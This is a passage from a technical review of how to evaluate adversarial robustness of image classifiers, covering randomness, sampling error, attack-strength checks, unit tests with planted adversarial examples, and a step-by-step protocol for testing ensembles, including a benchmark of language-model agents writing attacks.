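The draws must be fresh because the search favours perturbations that were tried on unlucky draws. Suppose an attacker tries 100 useless perturbations, with 20 draws each, on the same model, which errs on 5% of draws. There is an 80% chance that the model makes four or more mistakes on at least one of the perturbations, an apparent error rate of at least 20%. On fresh draws, the model would err on that perturbation only 5% of the time.

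The model may misclassify an image before the attack but get it right on the next draw. Counting all initially misclassified images as permanent failures makes the measured accuracy too low, while retesting them without attacking them can make it too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked every image, including those misclassified at first.

Fixing the random numbers also avoids chance failures. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) uses a fixed set of noise vectors when it runs a series of attacks on one image. This makes the model deterministic, which can change the result considerably. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues attacked DiffPure, the diffusion-based purifier, with APGD. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between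 two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. A single pattern also gives the attacker consistent gradients, so part of the difference may come from a stronger attack.

Counting any mistake in many draws is legitimate if the attacker can submit the same image many times, a threat that Lucas and colleagues call the "Nag Factor". Such a result needs to include the number of attempts and the same count for clean images. For the 5% model and 20 attempts, both figures would be 36%, which would show that the attack contributed nothing.

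### Sampling error

When a deterministic model has accuracy $p$ and the evaluator draws $n$ images at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. In percentage points either way, that is:

| Images | At 11% accuracy | At 50% accuracy | At 74% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
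| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The 11% that Zhang and colleagues measured on 100 images is therefore compatible with about 5% to 17% on a larger set. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets none of 100 images right, the formula gives an error of zero, although the model's accuracy could still be as high as 3%.

Accuracy measured on all 10,000 test images has no sampling error for that test set. The last row applies when that accuracy is used to estimate how the model would do on new images of the same kind.

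Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, because images on which both succeed or both fail cancel out. If only the first model is right on $b$ images and only the second on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} .$$

With 1,000 images, $b = 40$ and $c = 20$, the difference is 2 points and its standard error is about 0.8. If the evaluator had tested each model on its own random sample, with accuracies near 50%, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, and a 2-point difference would have been little evidence that the models differ.

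Many papers leave out images that a model misclassified before the attack. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* computes success rates this way. Attacks on the same model can then be compared because they all use the same images, but different models may be tested on different images, which makes their results harder to compare.

### Images that no longer show their original class

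Adversarial accuracy is based on the assumption, which Carlini and colleagues state, that small changes do not alter an image's true class. If a change within 8/255 makes an image of a horse look like a dog to people, the test still counts the answer "dog" as a mistake, so the measured accuracy would be too low for a classifier that agreed with people.

Fort challenged the assumption in a lecture at EPFL in November 2024. He showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images, with changes of at most 8/255, and a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model did. This is weak evidence because Fort had selected the images, the short list made agreement easier, and his note gives neither a count of answers nor a comparison with the unaltered images. The demonstration suggests that some attacked images also mislead people,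 but it doesn't show how common they are.

In a similar demonstration in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the speaker asked the audience which of two images looked more like a cat. The speaker estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the image altered to look like a cat to computer vision models. A small perturbation may therefore sway people's choices, which is a weaker effect than changing the class they see.

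*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (the scaling-law study) gives the only estimate of how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network, the one at the top of RobustBench, and saved the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images, assigned each image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered originals.

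On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the original images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all the other 7,371 images, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the full test set.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images showed no clear object of the original class.

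The study is much stronger evidence than the lecture demonstrations because it covers every failure of one network and includes the originals for comparison. But three colleagues are a small, unrepresentative group, and seeing each attacked image before its original may have helped them label the original. They also mislabelled some originals. If the 25% means percentage points, the attack accounts for only about 660 of the 954 mistakes they made on average, or 6.6% of the test set instead of nearly 10%.

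Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction favours the network, since it removes only images on which the network failed, and AutoAttack might have found another adversarial example for the same original that people would still recognise. Another network would have a different set of invalid images, so corrected scores are comparable only if the same set is removed for every network.

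If the 727 judgements are right, a classifier that sees images as people do could score at most about 93%, and less if harmful changes also exist for images that the network classified correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues put the limit near 90% and note that their extrapolation to ever larger networks and datasets levels off at about the same value. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure depends on one network's failures and three people's judgements.

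The formula for adversarial accuracy has no such limit. A classifier could score 100% by keeping the original label even when people see another class, unless an attacker could turn two test images with different labels into the same image, which would require the two to differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value.

Changed labels explain only a minority of the best network's failures. By the study's rule, the people or GPT-4 could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images it misclassified, so about 72% of the failures are still mistakes even if the labels of all the other images changed.

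## How can one tell whether an attack was strong enough?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy, and evaluators can't tell from the figure alone how far apart the two are. They can, however, test the attack by comparing its results with facts that hold for every model, or by running it on a problem whose solution they already know.

### The quick checks of 2019

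In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of flaws found in evaluations that later attacks had overturned. Four of its checks require little more than rerunning attacks with different settings.

One check is to raise the attack's budget, which must never raise accuracy. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a deterministic classifier can be right on at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, since each class makes up a tenth of it. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must be 0% unless the classifier gives every image the same label. The published evaluation of the ensemble with error-correcting codes failed this check.

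Another check is to double the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the original attack had not converged. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but some defences have required a million. They see little reason to stop early, because hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

An iterated attack should also beat a single-step attack, because it can correct its direction after each step. If it does worse, the step size or the code is probably wrong.

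Finally, white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. If a search without gradients fools the model on images where PGD fails, PGD has missed adversarial examples, probably because of masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since an average can hide such cases.

Gomes ran several of these comparisons on CIFAR-10 networks. SPSA, the black-box attack in the table, estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

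| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD images | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| *Adversarial Interpolation Training* | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

The network in the middle row fails the checks. Doubling the budget hardly lowers its accuracy, and PGD without any limit still fails on 4% of the images. The network in the last row, which was trained normally except for a cap on the size of the weight updates, passes the checks. PGD beats both FGSM and SPSA, and accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. Yet PGD leaves 11.5% accuracy at 8/255, while AutoAttack leaves none.

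Passing these checks therefore doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Most of them compare attacks with each other, and the attacks may all miss the same images. The check at large budgets shows only that the attack works where adversarial examples are plentiful. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry's, don't satisfy all of them.

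### A unit test with a planted adversarial example

A stricter test is to run the attack on a model that certainly has an adversarial example. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence itself, so that whatever hinders the attack stays in place. For each test image they proceed as follows:

1. They draw 999 random points well inside the budget and one point at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel value has changed by the full 8/255.
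2. They run these points and the original image through the network and record the features that enter its last layer.
3. They replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to separate the corner point from all the others. If it can't do so perfectly, they skip the image.
4. They rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, since very large or small logits can make an attack fail.
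5. They run the original attack on the new classifier. The corner point is within the budget and has a different label from the original image, so a strong enough attack should find it or another adversarial example.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence and also ran a random search on each new classifier. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong enough.

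Adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the corner point makes the test harder. On one defence, the original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, APGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, PGD and APGD scored lower, while FAB still found every planted example. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that success rate, or if random search does about as well, the evaluation isn't trustworthy.

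The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Stronger attacks broke all 13 defences, so all 13 evaluations were flawed and the test caught 11 of them. The result is therefore not an estimate of how common weak evaluations are.

Two of those defences had never been broken before. The original attack on one of them found only 4% of the planted examples, because batch normalisation's stored averages kept changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

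The evaluation of EMPIR, the ensemble of networks with different numerical precision, was one of the two that wrongly passed. Its attack aimed away from the label that the ensemble predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The unit test can't catch this because its two-class classifier always labels the original image correctly. The test was too easy for the other defence, where random search succeeded more than 75% of the time even with 9,999 inner points.

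An attack that scores low on the test can still be useful. Four of the 13 stronger attacks also failed the test, although they had already broken the defences. The accuracies they measured are valid upper bounds, but a better attack might lower them. The same applies to the corrected attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which scored 60%.

An ensemble needs its own version of the test. For the ensemble that uses error-correcting codes, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a set of two-class readouts instead of a single layer. If the members are separate networks, an evaluator can refit the last layer of each one on the same points and keep the combination rule. All members then change their prediction at the corner point, so the ensemble does too, whether it averages, votes or picks a member at random. Putting a single new layer on top of all the members' features would remove the combination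 rule, and that rule may be what weakens the attack.

Even this version can miss a weak attack, because the planted example fools every member at once. Adaptive PGD failed on randomised ensembles whose members had to be fooled separately. An evaluator can test for that failure by planting the example in only one member and checking whether the attack lowers expected accuracy.

### Indicators of attack failure

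The unit test reveals that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause in the attack's own record. They define six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | EOT |
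| Lost success | The final image is harmless, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image of the run |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The image fools a stand-in but not the real model | A stand-in or loss that covers the whole defence |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a budget | A different loss |

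Pintor and colleagues check the gradient and the stability of the loss on ten images before they run the attack, because a problem with either would make the full run useless. Afterwards, they check whether the attack found an adversarial example but failed to return it, stopped before it converged, or failed to transfer from a surrogate model to the target. If the attack still fails and none of these explains it, they run it on a few images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

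For example, ADP, the ensemble that trains its members to disagree about the wrong classes, kept 48% accuracy on 100 images under the original ten-step attack with a budget of 0.031. The search was unfinished on every image, and raising the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy to 0%.

An attack can seem weaker than it is because of which image the software returns. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD programs in four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last image of a run even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer attacks because it returns the original image when it can't fool the model it runs on. If an evaluator uses it to attack an ensemble's averaged logits and then tests the resulting images on the ensemble's vote, many of those images would be unaltered. The altered images that AutoAttack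 discarded might still have fooled the vote.

The last indicator seems to raise false alarms. It flagged all six robust models that Pintor and colleagues took from recent papers, and they concluded that the models' evaluations were unreliable. But Gomes had tested networks from three of the same papers, and PGD without a budget fooled them on every image. The result therefore depends on how the unlimited attack is set up, and a failure may be due more to that attack than to the model. Pintor and colleagues also warn that an evaluation with no flags may still be too weak.

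AutoAttack's software has simpler warnings. Besides the one about Square, it warns if the model's output is random or if gradients are zero. RobustBench also flags entries on which Square finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. Pintor and colleagues object that Square takes a lot of computation and may fail too, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the attack was strong enough. The warnings also don't repair the attack. AutoAttack can still overestimate the adversarial accuracy of an ensemble that averages probabilities, as it did for the GAL ensemble. Such an ensemble may not trigger the warnings about randomness and zero gradients, because its output is deterministic and its gradient is usually not zero.

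### A separate checking script

None of these tests catches an attack that exceeds the budget. For that, the evaluator needs a separate script that shares no code with the attack and reads the finished images from disk:

```
X  = original test images, loaded from the dataset
Xa = attacked images, loaded from disk
y  = true labels, loaded from the dataset

require: Xa and X have the same shape and order
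require: every value of Xa is between 0 and 1
require: every |Xa - X| is at most 8/255 + 0.000001

model = the complete original defence, in evaluation mode
print accuracy of model on X
print accuracy of model on Xa
print largest |Xa - X| for each image
```

The script loads the original images from the dataset because the attack may have overwritten its own copy. The small tolerance allows for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. The files must store exact values, since JPEG compression could change a pixel by more than the attack did. For a randomized model, the script averages over fresh random draws.

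*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses the same separation to grade attacks automatically. The attacker may use any method but must submit 1,000 altered images within a fixed limit, and the grader computes the accuracy on them.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Designing an attack for each defence takes expertise, so researchers have tried to automate it. Yao and colleagues (2021) built Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches combinations of attacks, settings and loss functions for the one that works best on a given model. According to Pintor and colleagues, it outperforms AutoAttack but needs much more computation. Such a search can only combine the parts it starts with, so a new kind of defence may still defeat it.

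Language models can write new attack code instead. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent, a language model that can run programs and revise its work, is given a defence's code and must break it. It first gets the defended model running, then makes it differentiable, then tries a single FGSM step, and finally extends this to PGD. The agent succeeds if accuracy under attack falls below half of the clean accuracy.

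| Agent | Textbook-style code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (given as 13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

The paper reports six successes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code, but a figure caption gives nine. Either way, the gap between the two kinds of code is large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11, so most failures came before the attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

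A perfect score on the research code is probably out of reach, because some of the defences are robust by this standard. The TRADES network, for example, keeps more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. But the agents also failed on EMPIR and two other ensembles that experts had broken by hand. Their best attack left 62.9% accuracy on the ensemble with error-correcting codes, where Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy to below 5%. On *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the agents' best attack left 83.7% accuracy, while the corrected manual attack left 11%.

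These figures date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced both versions of Claude. They show how hard the task was for agents then, but are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### A protocol for evaluating an ensemble

The following order puts the cheap tests first, so that the evaluator doesn't spend days running a faulty attack.

1. **Define the claim.** Write down the budget, the test images, the members and the combination rule, including how it breaks ties. For a random ensemble, also state how often the attacker may submit the same image. A different rule makes a different classifier, and its accuracy says nothing certain about the original.
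2. **Measure clean accuracy.** Put every member in evaluation mode and test the members and the ensemble on unaltered images. This exposes errors in preprocessing and gives an upper limit for all later figures.
3. **Write and test the checking script.** It should reproduce the clean accuracy on unaltered images and reject an image with one value changed by 9/255. All later results depend on it.
4. **Inspect the gradients.** On about ten images, check the gradient of each member and of the combined output. If only the combined gradient is zero or unstable, the rule needs a smooth stand-in. If a member's own gradient is useless, repair that first, since no stand-in for the rule can help.
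5. **Attack each member separately.** Test the resulting images on the complete ensemble. This gives an upper bound that a good attack on the ensemble should improve on.
6. **Attack the ensemble with several objectives.** Use the mean logit margin, the margins of the members that are still right, and the weakest of those members. For a random ensemble, also visit the members one at a time. No single objective is best for every ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues usually built a better loss, chose a way to minimise it, and repeated both steps with what they had learnt from the failures.
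7. **Attack an undefended copy.** Combine ordinarily trained networks with the same rule and run the same attacks. Accuracy should fall to about 0% at 8/255. If it doesn't, the combination rule is probably defeating the attack, because the members have no robustness of their own.
8. **Run the unit test.** Refit the members' last layers and keep the rule. The earlier steps compare attacks with each other, while this one compares them with a known answer. If the score is below 95%, return to step 6.
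9. **Increase the steps and restarts.** Double them on a few hundred images until accuracy stops falling. Before step 8, this could waste computation on an attack that no number of steps would fix.
10. **Try attacks that don't need the ensemble's gradients.** Run Square and transfer images from other networks, then examine the images that only these attacks fool. For a random ensemble, fix the draws while Square searches, so that it compares scores from the same member. If there are more than a few such images, the gradient attack needs more work.
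11. **Raise the budget.** Accuracy should fall steadily, to at most 10% at a budget of 0.5 and to zero at 1. This takes several runs, but can expose masking that the other checks missed.
12. **Run the final evaluation.** Attack all 10,000 test images with every useful attack, and keep the most harmful result for each image, since different attacks succeed on different images. Score the saved images with the checking script, on fresh draws if the ensemble is random. Publish the images, code, weights and settings so that others can check the figure without repeating the attack. Report it as an upper bound, next to the certified accuracy if there is one.
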